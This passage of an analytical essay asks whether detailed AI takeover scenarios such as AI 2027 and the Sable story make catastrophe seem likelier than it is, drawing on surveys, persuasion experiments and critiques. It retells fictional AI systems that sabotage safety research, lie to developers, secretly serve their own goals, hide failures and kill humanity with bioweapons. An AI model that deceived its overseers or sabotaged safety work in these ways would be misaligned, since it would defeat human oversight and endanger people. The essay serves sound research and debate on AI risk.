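No newer results are available to check this against. AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* from October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a view about policy and doesn't show how the wording of a risk affects how likely people think it is.

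### Why would "inability to control" raise the estimate?

The confirmation account offers an explanation. Other answers in the 2023 survey suggest that AI researchers saw plenty of evidence that AI would be hard to control. About 82% thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought it likely that some would often surprise people. Only 20% gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. These beliefs support the added conjunct, that humans will be unable to control AI, but not a deadline of 100 years.

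The deadline nevertheless seems to be a very probable detail. The mean for the deadline question was 89% of the mean for the broad one, which suggests that researchers who expected a catastrophe mostly expected it within a century. So the control question resembles the violinist's music lessons, which have support, and the deadline question resembles the umbrella, which is likely anyway. Only the detail with support raised the estimate. If people averaged the probabilities of the parts, the deadline should have raised it too.

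But the comparison is loose. "Within the next 100 years" reads as a limit on the outcome, whereas owning an umbrella is a separate fact about the violinist. People may find it easier to see that a time limit rules out some possibilities. Loss of control, unlike a deadline, is also a cause of the outcome, so an explanation based on causes predicts the same result as one based on confirmation. Nobody asked the respondents how strongly they thought the evidence supported either detail.

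Relevance explains the difference less well. Control is central to debates about AI risk, but this survey repeatedly asked researchers when AI would reach some milestone, so dates were central too. If relevance were enough to raise an estimate, the deadline would have had a good chance of doing so.

Unpacking doesn't quite fit either, because the control question names one route to catastrophe and leaves out the rest. But the question could have reminded people of a route they had overlooked, which is plausible even for AI researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and a third of them had never heard of the "AI alignment problem" or knew only the name. The same was true of 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation.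 A researcher who has rarely thought about these problems might read "future AI advances", think of better chatbots and answer 1%.

The published data would allow a test of whether the control question works as a reminder. About half of the 2023 respondents had rated 11 worrying scenarios earlier in the survey, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. If the question works as a reminder, it should have less effect on these respondents.

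Respondents may also have misread the question as "if humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", the kind of mistake that Tversky and Kahneman checked for in their heart attack survey. A few such misreadings would be enough to produce nearly the entire gap. If one respondent in 16 read the question this way and therefore answered 50 points higher, the mean would rise by 3.1 points.

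The word "disempowerment" may also affect the answers, because people who cannot control the most powerful systems in the world have arguably been disempowered already. The control question may therefore draw attention to disempowerment, while readers of the broad question may think mainly of extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

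Grace and colleagues used several wordings to learn what worried people and how much the phrasing mattered. As with the Poland forecasts, the narrower question may have drawn answers that were too high, because people misread it or mistook confirmation for probability. It may instead have been a useful reminder, in which case the answers to the broad question were too low. The questions were not designed to separate these explanations, and the answers cannot show which is right.

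### Other changes in wording had larger effects

Every respondent in the 2023 survey also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A random half of them then answered the broad question, and their average answer was 16.2%. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are presumably both extremely bad, so the second figure should not be much higher than the first.

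The question format may explain part of the 2023 gap, since the Tel Aviv physicians also gave too much weight to an outcome when the question left its alternatives vague. It can't explain the whole gap, because the averages in 2022 were 14% and 15.7% with the same two formats. Some respondents may not have counted disempowerment as "extremely bad".

In another part of the survey, people who first considered particular cases were more sceptical. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that might be among the last to be automated. When this group answered almost the same question about every *occupation*, its combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

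Grace and colleagues mention these examples as one of several possible causes of the 69-year gap. If they are right, this may be because "machines can do every job" is a conjunction of a huge number of claims. Listing its parts reminds people of the hardest ones, whereas listing different routes to a catastrophe reminds them that it could happen in more than one way. A step-by-step scenario could have either effect, depending on whether the reader sees each step as another thing that has to happen or as a reason to expect the ending.

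The largest wording effect comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project that Karger, Tetlock and colleagues described in 2023. In the main tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The wording effect appeared in a separate group of college graduates. Some of them first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who were asked the ordinary question.

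AI Impacts doubts that the same problem affects its survey of researchers. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would probably write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher estimates, although they had presumably met more examples of rare events. These are good reasons not to assume that every answer of 5% stands for a much smaller probability. The tournament changed both the examples and the answer format, so its result doesn't show which change lowered the answers, or whether the lower answers were more accurate.

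None of this shows whether detail makes a catastrophe seem likelier, because the lightning example would presumably lower estimates for broad and narrow claims alike. But it does mean that a comparison is only useful if both groups answer in the same format. For instance, it would be a mistake to compare one survey's probability for a detailed scenario with another survey's probability for extinction and attribute the difference to the added detail.

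### Did a talk at Harvard persuade people with a story?

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's estimates of AI existential risk before and after the event.

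Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. They answered the broad question from Grace and colleagues' survey by choosing one of seven ranges, and were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but as with the AI researchers, it exaggerates the change. Here, it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

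| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with the others.

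An argument the newcomers had never heard could reasonably change their minds, while people who already knew it would have taken it into account. The newcomers' response therefore doesn't necessarily show that a frightening story works best on people who don't know the subject. Kestin and Soares interpret the other group's response similarly, suggesting that the experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, although only two of the ten experts changed their views at all.

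The event combined arguments, examples, objections and a committed speaker, and no comparison group heard the same arguments without a narrative. Even the overall rise is hard to interpret, because people who have just heard a speaker argue for high risk may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The survey also asked only about the plain outcome, and testing for a conjunction fallacy would have required a second question about a particular route to that outcome.

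The audience's high starting point doesn't show that the added instruction inflated its answers either. "Assume that companies proceed unimpeded" is a condition, and a conditional probability can correctly be higher than an unconditional one. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title.

### Has anyone tested an AI catastrophe story?

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to read a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, then asked them how likely the story was and how likely its outcome was, leaving out the details. Several studies have come close.

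AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls of about 570 Americans. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. Twenty per cent raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it.

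One of the eleven was a decoy. The same introduction as the others presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. So asking readers whether a text is convincing is a poor substitute for asking them about probability.

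In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Mentioning possible objections in a story could therefore confound tests of scenarios, by lowering estimates for reasons unrelated to the story's level of detail.

In the poll, the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents raised them less. We might have expected the opposite if "inability to control" sways people because it suggests a hostile machine. But only about 45 people read each argument, too few for a reliable ranking.

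Field's survey did include something like a story, a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Field randomly assigned each of the 111 experts to read either this or one of three other texts. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Agreement ratings are not probabilities. The texts also came from different authors who made different arguments, so a difference in their effects could not be attributed to vividness alone.

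Tabi Ward and colleagues isolated vividness better in an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. Each person read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, and others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those with a victim raised it more. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed the difference to the vividness of the victim stories.

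Concern combines how likely something seems with how bad it would be, as Grace and colleagues noted about their own ratings of worrying scenarios. A story about one person poisoned by a nerve agent may make the harm feel worse without making it seem more probable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) also measured concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, their three experiments with over 10,000 people found that concern about AI's current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. This finding doesn't show whether a detailed route to catastrophe makes the catastrophe seem more likely.

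### The missing experiment

A direct test would need at least four groups, chosen at random:

| Group | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Comparison | A text of the same length about some harmless use of AI |
| Argument | The facts and reasons for expecting AI to take control, with no sequence of events |
| Supported story | The same facts and reasons, told as a sequence of events that they support |
| Unsupported story | The same story, but with some details replaced by others that are as probable and as relevant, and that nothing in the text supports |

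Everyone would then judge, in random order, how likely it is that AI systems will take control from humans and how likely it is that they will do so through the events in a short summary. The two story groups would each get a summary of their own version, and the other groups would be split between the two summaries. Beforehand, separate volunteers would rate each detail for probability, support and relevance so that researchers could match the two stories.

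If the argument and the supported story raise estimates of the plain outcome equally, readers are responding to the reasons. If the story raises them more, telling the events in sequence has its own effect, though that could be because stories are easier to follow or remember. Anyone who rates the summary as more likely than the plain outcome has committed the conjunction fallacy, whatever they learned from the text. If people do this more often with supported details than with unsupported ones, confirmation becomes the best explanation, because the two kinds of detail don't differ in other ways.

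The experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in means, assuming the answers varied as much as the AI researchers' did. A small study could easily miss an effect the size of the one in Grace and colleagues' survey.

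## How probable do the authors of AI takeover scenarios say their stories are?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, has also warned people to distrust detailed stories about the future. In *Burdensome Details* (2007), he recalls someone who was mesmerised by a futurist's theory that universes replicate through black holes, which advanced civilisations manufacture because universes have evolved to make them do so. Yudkowsky replied that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason than for this particular one. Evidence that universes replicate supports only that claim, not the rest of the futurist's story.

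Yudkowsky's remedy is to ask how the storyteller knows each detail. If a forecast of nanotechnological war begins with China rejecting an arms control agreement, for example, a reader can ask why the forecast names China. Yudkowsky also suggests counting improbability in bits, where each bit halves a claim's probability. In one experiment, 68% of people thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to both fund support for unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to fund support for unwed mothers. Suppose the cut has a 1 in 2 chance (one bit) and the support for mothers has a 1 in 16 chance (four bits). If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 32 (five bits).

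Yudkowsky thought people make this error by averaging a likely claim with an unlikely one, an explanation that did badly in the violinist experiments. The advice about details doesn't depend on that explanation, since an uncertain detail lowers a story's probability no matter why people find the detail attractive. His advice to the forecasters who considered an invasion of Poland is more debatable. He says they should have cut their estimate at least fourfold, which assumes it was too high, but the other group's estimate may have been too low. He allows for this, suggesting that the forecasters could have thought about what might cause a break in relations.

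A reader commenting on the essay defends detailed scenarios, arguing that their authors mostly mean that "something like this will happen" and add details because many people find examples easier to grasp than abstractions. The commenter concedes that some readers will mistake the details for the claim. So we need to know what a scenario's authors are claiming before we can decide whether they have committed the conjunction fallacy.

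### The story of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

| Date | Main events |
|---|---|
| 2025 | The first AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and trains Agent-1, which is very good at helping with AI research. |
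| 2026 | AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by 50%. China pools its AI research under state control. AI begins to take jobs. |
| January and February 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of progress. China steals it. |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a faster and cheaper coder than the best humans. It reasons in a form that people cannot read. |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and it sabotages safety research. OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this but no proof. |
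| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the researchers' warning. A committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. |

The AI Futures Project's story splits at the committee's vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 wins the trust of American officials and starts to run a fast-growing robot economy in 2028. In 2029, the United States and China agree to replace their rival AI systems with a shared one, Consensus-1. Neither country realises that both systems are misaligned and have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

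In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and humans keep control of the most powerful AI.

### What the authors claim for it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call the scenario in *AI 2027* their "best guess" and say they aim for predictive accuracy, but they also say it shows only one of many possible futures. They wrote it period by period, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the introduction to the PDF edition, they add that "much of this is guesswork".

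A best guess can easily be improbable. "Yale" was the best guess about Latif's law school, although its probability was only 38%, and a story with dozens of events will be far less probable. Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. Lifland also said that the team hoped to reach a wide audience, because a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. A scenario can feel real without seeming probable, but the team chose a form that it expected to move people more than an abstract argument would.

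The main text gives no probability for the story as a whole, though the authors do give estimates for some of its parts.

**The date.** When the scenario appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that could do everything people can. Their medians, the dates by which they thought its arrival was as likely as not, were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 12%, and spread the rest over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the cumulative probability wouldn't pass 50% until 2029. The gap was larger for one earlier milestone. In the story, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Lifland's median for such a system was 2030. The authors also thought that the next stage, in which AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything,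 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story.

A few weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project explained part of the gap between mode and median in a blog post about its critics. Suppose that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. An author who always picks the more likely option would leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so a delay from at least one of them is likely. The post was replying to a writer called Yitzi, whose alternative timeline included all three shocks, a combination that is even less likely, at 2.7%.

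Lifland made a similar point on AXRP. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it never happens in five years is about 16%. A story that picks the most likely event at every step will therefore be too uneventful. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more surprises, but each would have been improbable and given critics something to attack.

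In the scenario, AI systems first pursue things like knowledge, influence and resources as a means to other ends, then come to value them for their own sake. Lifland recalled that the team gave this outcome a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%". By the conjunction rule, any story that includes these goals can be no more probable than that. This holds even if the figure was conditional on everything earlier in the story, because multiplying it by the probability of those earlier events can't increase it. The probability of the full race ending must be well below 20%, since it also requires the theft, the vote, the treaty and other events.

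The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, but did not give a probability for either ending in the main text. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote a second ending mainly to explore what success would require, and because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. That puts the general outcome above 50%, while his co-author Lifland puts a necessary part of the detailed story at 20% or less. The comparison is rough, since Lifland was speaking from memory and Kokotajlo's estimate assumes that the race continues, but the figures are in the order that the conjunction rule requires.

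### The invented route in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate the route from the outcome more sharply in their September 2025 book. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building AI that is smarter than humans at everything. This claim doesn't include a route or a date.

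The second of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about one route to extinction. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, this part is titled "One Extinction Scenario" and begins when a fictional company called Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable. The word "One" presents the story as an example, while the book's title states the ending as a general prediction.

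Sable has a long-term memory and works better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context changed both features in its retelling. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a major design breakthrough. If so, the prediction doesn't depend on either feature, and someone could think the book's exact story has almost no chance of happening while being nearly certain of how things would end.

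A beginner at chess can expect to lose to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. *AI 2027* makes this comparison about its own story and describes its account from late 2027 onward as a guess at the moves of a much stronger player. But the beginner has good evidence for expecting to lose, because grandmasters have beaten beginners in countless games. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument for the ending.

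The ending is also a stronger claim than its short wording suggests. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a conjunction, because it is true only if the safety methods of every possible developer fail. However, a single cause, such as a flaw common to all current methods, could make them all fail.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, argues that the book lacks the evidence needed to support its title. Its authors complain that the book relies on "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with parables, and that nearly every chapter is either a story or opens with one. Whether or not this is fair to the arguments, it identifies a real danger for readers. Yudkowsky and Soares invented Sable, so what Sable does is not evidence about real AI systems. The story can show readers who had never imagined a takeover what one might involve. But a reader who becomes more confident in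 the ending just because the story was easy to picture makes much the same mistake Yudkowsky described in 2007.

### Is *AI 2027* another Linda problem?

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus compares *AI 2027* to the Linda problem, observing that people love vivid, concrete scenarios but are bad at judging how probable they are. Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims that human-level AI is near, thinks *AI 2027* gets its effect more from narrative technique than from forecasting. Many of its details make the story easier to picture without giving any reason to believe it. In one passage, a troubled President wonders whether the AIs are really on America's side, and another describes what officials think of Agent-3 instead of how anyone could build it.

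Marcus calls the plot a "house of improbable longshots". As an illustration, he supposes that the story depends on eight independent events, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of all eight happening is then 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. He concludes that there is practically no chance that human-like pets will have replaced us within a decade, as they do at the end of the race story.

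Marcus is right that the full story is very improbable, and Lifland would agree. But Marcus's calculation exaggerates how improbable it is because it treats the steps as independent. Superhuman coders, for example, would make superhuman AI researchers much more likely. If the first step had a 5% chance and each of the other seven had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the total would be about 0.14%, which is still small but 36 million times larger than Marcus's figure. Marcus says he assumes independence only for simplicity, but most of his result comes from that assumption.

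The conclusion also treats the probability of the story as the probability of its ending. Multiplying the probabilities of the eight steps gives the probability of reaching the ending through those steps, but other routes could lead there too. Marcus also points out that if capable research agents arrive late, every later step is delayed. That makes a takeover by 2030 less likely, but it may not make an eventual takeover less likely.

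Marcus has a better argument about presentation. An appendix to *AI 2027* gives three forecasts for the arrival of superhuman coding, and only one gives it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. Marcus complains that readers of the main story would never know this. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shares the authors' worries, made a similar criticism in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He predicted a backlash from people who would misread the forecast, and wished the authors had warned of it more visibly than in places such as a footnote. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later.

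The authors' reply to another critic, Steve Newman, bears on the question of independence. The AI Futures Project recounts in its blog post that the authors estimated superintelligence would take about a hundred years of purely human research, and predicted that AI would cut this to about a year. Newman objected that this would require every part of the research to speed up by roughly the same amount, and that there would probably be a bottleneck somewhere. The underlying principle is Amdahl's law. If 95% of the work became 250 times faster and the other 5% didn't speed up, the whole process would be only about 19 times faster.

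The authors endorsed a response from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt argued that once AI systems are better than the best human researchers at everything, they can do whatever people could have done, so the hard parts of research no longer need separate breakthroughs. One advance would then satisfy many of the conditions at once. Greenblatt conceded that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck. The response also helps only with the technical steps, since better AI researchers do not guarantee that a committee will vote 6–4 or that China will accept a particular treaty.

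### Could people survive the bioweapon?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts the dispute over dates aside and concentrates on the end of the race story. The AI's powers grow enormously while human defences hardly improve, even though the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that people with access to such technology could survive the attack, and disputes three assumptions:

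- **Biological weapons would spread unnoticed.** Cleaner indoor air might reduce the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, that is an 18-fold reduction, which Buterin thinks would stop even measles. Sensors that recognised unfamiliar viruses would also make a secret release difficult.
- **The AI could hack any defence.** Buterin expects advanced AI to favour defenders in the long run, because developers could use it to find the flaws in their software before releasing it.
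- **The AI could persuade people not to defend themselves.** People could have AI assistants of their own that warned them about manipulation.

If Buterin is right only about the bioweapon, the story needs a different final step, but the outcome may be the same. Lifland told AXRP that extinction would be "overdetermined" once misaligned systems were running everything, and that the bioweapon was just one mechanism the team had chosen. Agent-5 lobbies officials extremely well in the story, but the authors also think the plot would still work if it were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist.

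However, Buterin challenges more than the final step, arguing that even the most powerful AI could not easily dispose of everyone else. If he is right, extinction is not overdetermined. The disagreement depends on whether the strongest AI would have serious rivals. Buterin assumes that the second-strongest AI would be free to help people install filters and sensors. In the race ending, the American and Chinese systems have joined forces by then, Consensus-1 has no rival, and the systems people would rely on to design their defences are planning the attack.

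Buterin's defence is also a conjunction. He says it requires local authorities to control their own security, the AI to be unable to hack every defence at once, and people to remain willing to defend themselves. If these conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be 12.5%. As with Marcus's eight steps, they probably aren't independent, because strong rival AI systems would make each of them more likely. The defence also doesn't have to work perfectly, since a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter the AI from trying. Buterin calls his own arguments speculative and also asks people not to treat specific details of *AI 2027* as near-certain.

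### A hopeful story faces the same test

In the slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project describes how humans could stay in control. After the same events up to October 2027, all of these things have to happen:

1. The committee votes to slow down.
2. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down.
3. They find a way to train an AI system with the right goals by January 2028.
4. The President gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, which helps it stay ahead of China without a war.
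5. None of the powerful people who fantasise about using AI to seize control of the world goes through with it.
6. Each new system keeps the right goals, including the superintelligent Safer-4, although its developers can no longer fully check.
7. China's AI, which is misaligned, agrees to a deal with Safer-4 and keeps to it.

If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance once the previous ones had happened, all seven would happen only 21% of the time, and that assumes everything before the vote has already happened. Marcus's criticism therefore applies as much to the hopeful story as to the frightening one. A reader who is reassured because each step follows naturally from the last may be making the same mistake as one who finds the race ending convincing.

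The authors were not confident in this ending either. Lifland agreed with AXRP's interviewer that humanity gets luckier in it than we should expect. The team had tried to write a version in which people had much longer to solve the problem, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. That is some evidence that such a route would be difficult, though a small group's failure to imagine one doesn't show that none exists.

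Safety also isn't necessarily improbable just because one route to it is. Humans could still be in control in 2030 because AI progress was slower than in the scenario. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, so he gave roughly even odds that the technology both endings depend on would arrive after the date by which almost everyone is dead in the race ending.

Readers can easily lose sight of these other possibilities when a story has two endings. Suppose the events up to the vote have a 5% chance of happening, and if they do, the race ending has a 60% chance and the slowdown a 40% chance. The two endings then have probabilities of 3% and 2%, which leaves a 95% chance of a future the story doesn't describe. Yet Buterin, a careful reader, summarises *AI 2027* as predicting that by 2030 we will get either utopia (from an American perspective) or annihilation.

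Some people would not call the slowdown ending hopeful. Rodriguez and Cox describe the endings of *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They contrast the scenario with the team's later *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to prevent runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after years of safety work. The team presents this as what should happen, so a low probability would not count against it in the same way. In July 2026, while arguing for a verified slowdown, Larsen told Axios that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo" (*First look*, 2026).

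### Which claims break the conjunction rule?

A person who gave the full race ending a 30% chance and an AI takeover by any route a 20% chance would commit the conjunction fallacy. None of the authors or critics discussed here makes such a claim. However, the error would be harder to detect in *AI 2027* than in most forecasts, because *AI 2027* doesn't give a probability for its whole story.

| Claim | Is it a conjunction fallacy? | Could it lead readers into one? |
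|---|---|---|
| 2027 was the single likeliest year for human-level AI | No | Not by itself, though readers may think it means "more likely than not" |
| *AI 2027* is a best guess about the future | No, because a best guess can be improbable | Yes, if readers judge the detailed story more probable than its outcome |
| The race ending is the most plausible one | No, because this compares two alternatives | Yes, if readers forget that it also needs every event before the vote |
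| Everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence | No, because it includes no particular route | Not by itself, but the Sable story might |
| The slowdown ending leaves humans in control | No | Yes, in the same way as the race ending |
| Eight unlikely steps make the ending practically impossible | No, but it treats one route as if it were the only one | No, though it could make them underestimate the outcome |
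| The United States and China should slow AI down together | No, because it is a recommendation | Not by itself, but a detailed story of the plan could |

The last column lists risks that nobody has tested yet. At least one reader avoided the error. A blogger at The NESS judges the AI 2027 scenario unlikely but its basic elements "all individually plausible" (*The AI 2027 Scenario*, 2026), as the conjunction rule would lead us to expect of a long story made from reasonable parts.

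## When events match a scenario, how much more probable does it become?

*AI 2027* contains dozens of dated predictions, so it is unusually easy to compare with events. By late 2026, enough of the early predictions had come true that several readers concluded the rest of the scenario had become more likely. How much more likely depends on what those predictions were about and whether people with quite different expectations had made the same ones.

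### How have the predictions fared?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they judged most of their other predictions to be on schedule. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%.

| Prediction | What happened |
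|---|---|
| AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were within two months of each other |
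| China's best models are about six months behind | They were about seven months behind |
| China pools its AI research by mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of this by August 2026 |

The percentages depend partly on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged. Seven of the 15 quantities in the February grading concerned computing power. Weighting every quantity equally gave an average pace of 75%, but they weighted each category equally, which gave the lower figure. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change of method.

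Outsiders have reached similar verdicts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 had more or less come true by the end of September. Its evidence included an 82% score on SWE-bench, but a commenter objected that the model had been allowed many parallel attempts at each problem. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) follows 53 predictions. In April 2026, it rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as too early to test.

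The takeover itself can't be checked yet, because in the scenario AI sabotages safety research in September 2027 and seizes control after that. The predictions that can be checked so far are about what AI can do, how much money it earns, and how companies and governments behave. The closest of these to a takeover describes an AI that flatters researchers and, in a few staged tests, hides its failures.

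### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has also kept revising its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, a smaller change than the one in November. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

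Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025, the combined benchmark score of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that by October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

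From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was below 4%. On this point, the scenario was more accurate than their forecasting model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes both the size of the effect and what follows from it. Anthropic may have given its researchers far more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Staff polls suggesting that AI made people's work many times faster also look too high to Tadepalli. A sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar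 question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which on the same assumptions implies a speed-up of about 1.3. (The comparison is uneven, because OpenAI's researchers would still have had an older model to use.)

Tadepalli's other objection matters more here. METR studied how far AI is automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often agree that this automation is coming but think progress will then stall for lack of data from other fields, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about the stall.

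A takeover is a further step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the date a capability appears, the date people can no longer change course, and the date of a visible takeover. Mowshowitz gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%, and calls losing control that year realistic but unlikely. But Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

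### A story can become four times as likely and remain improbable

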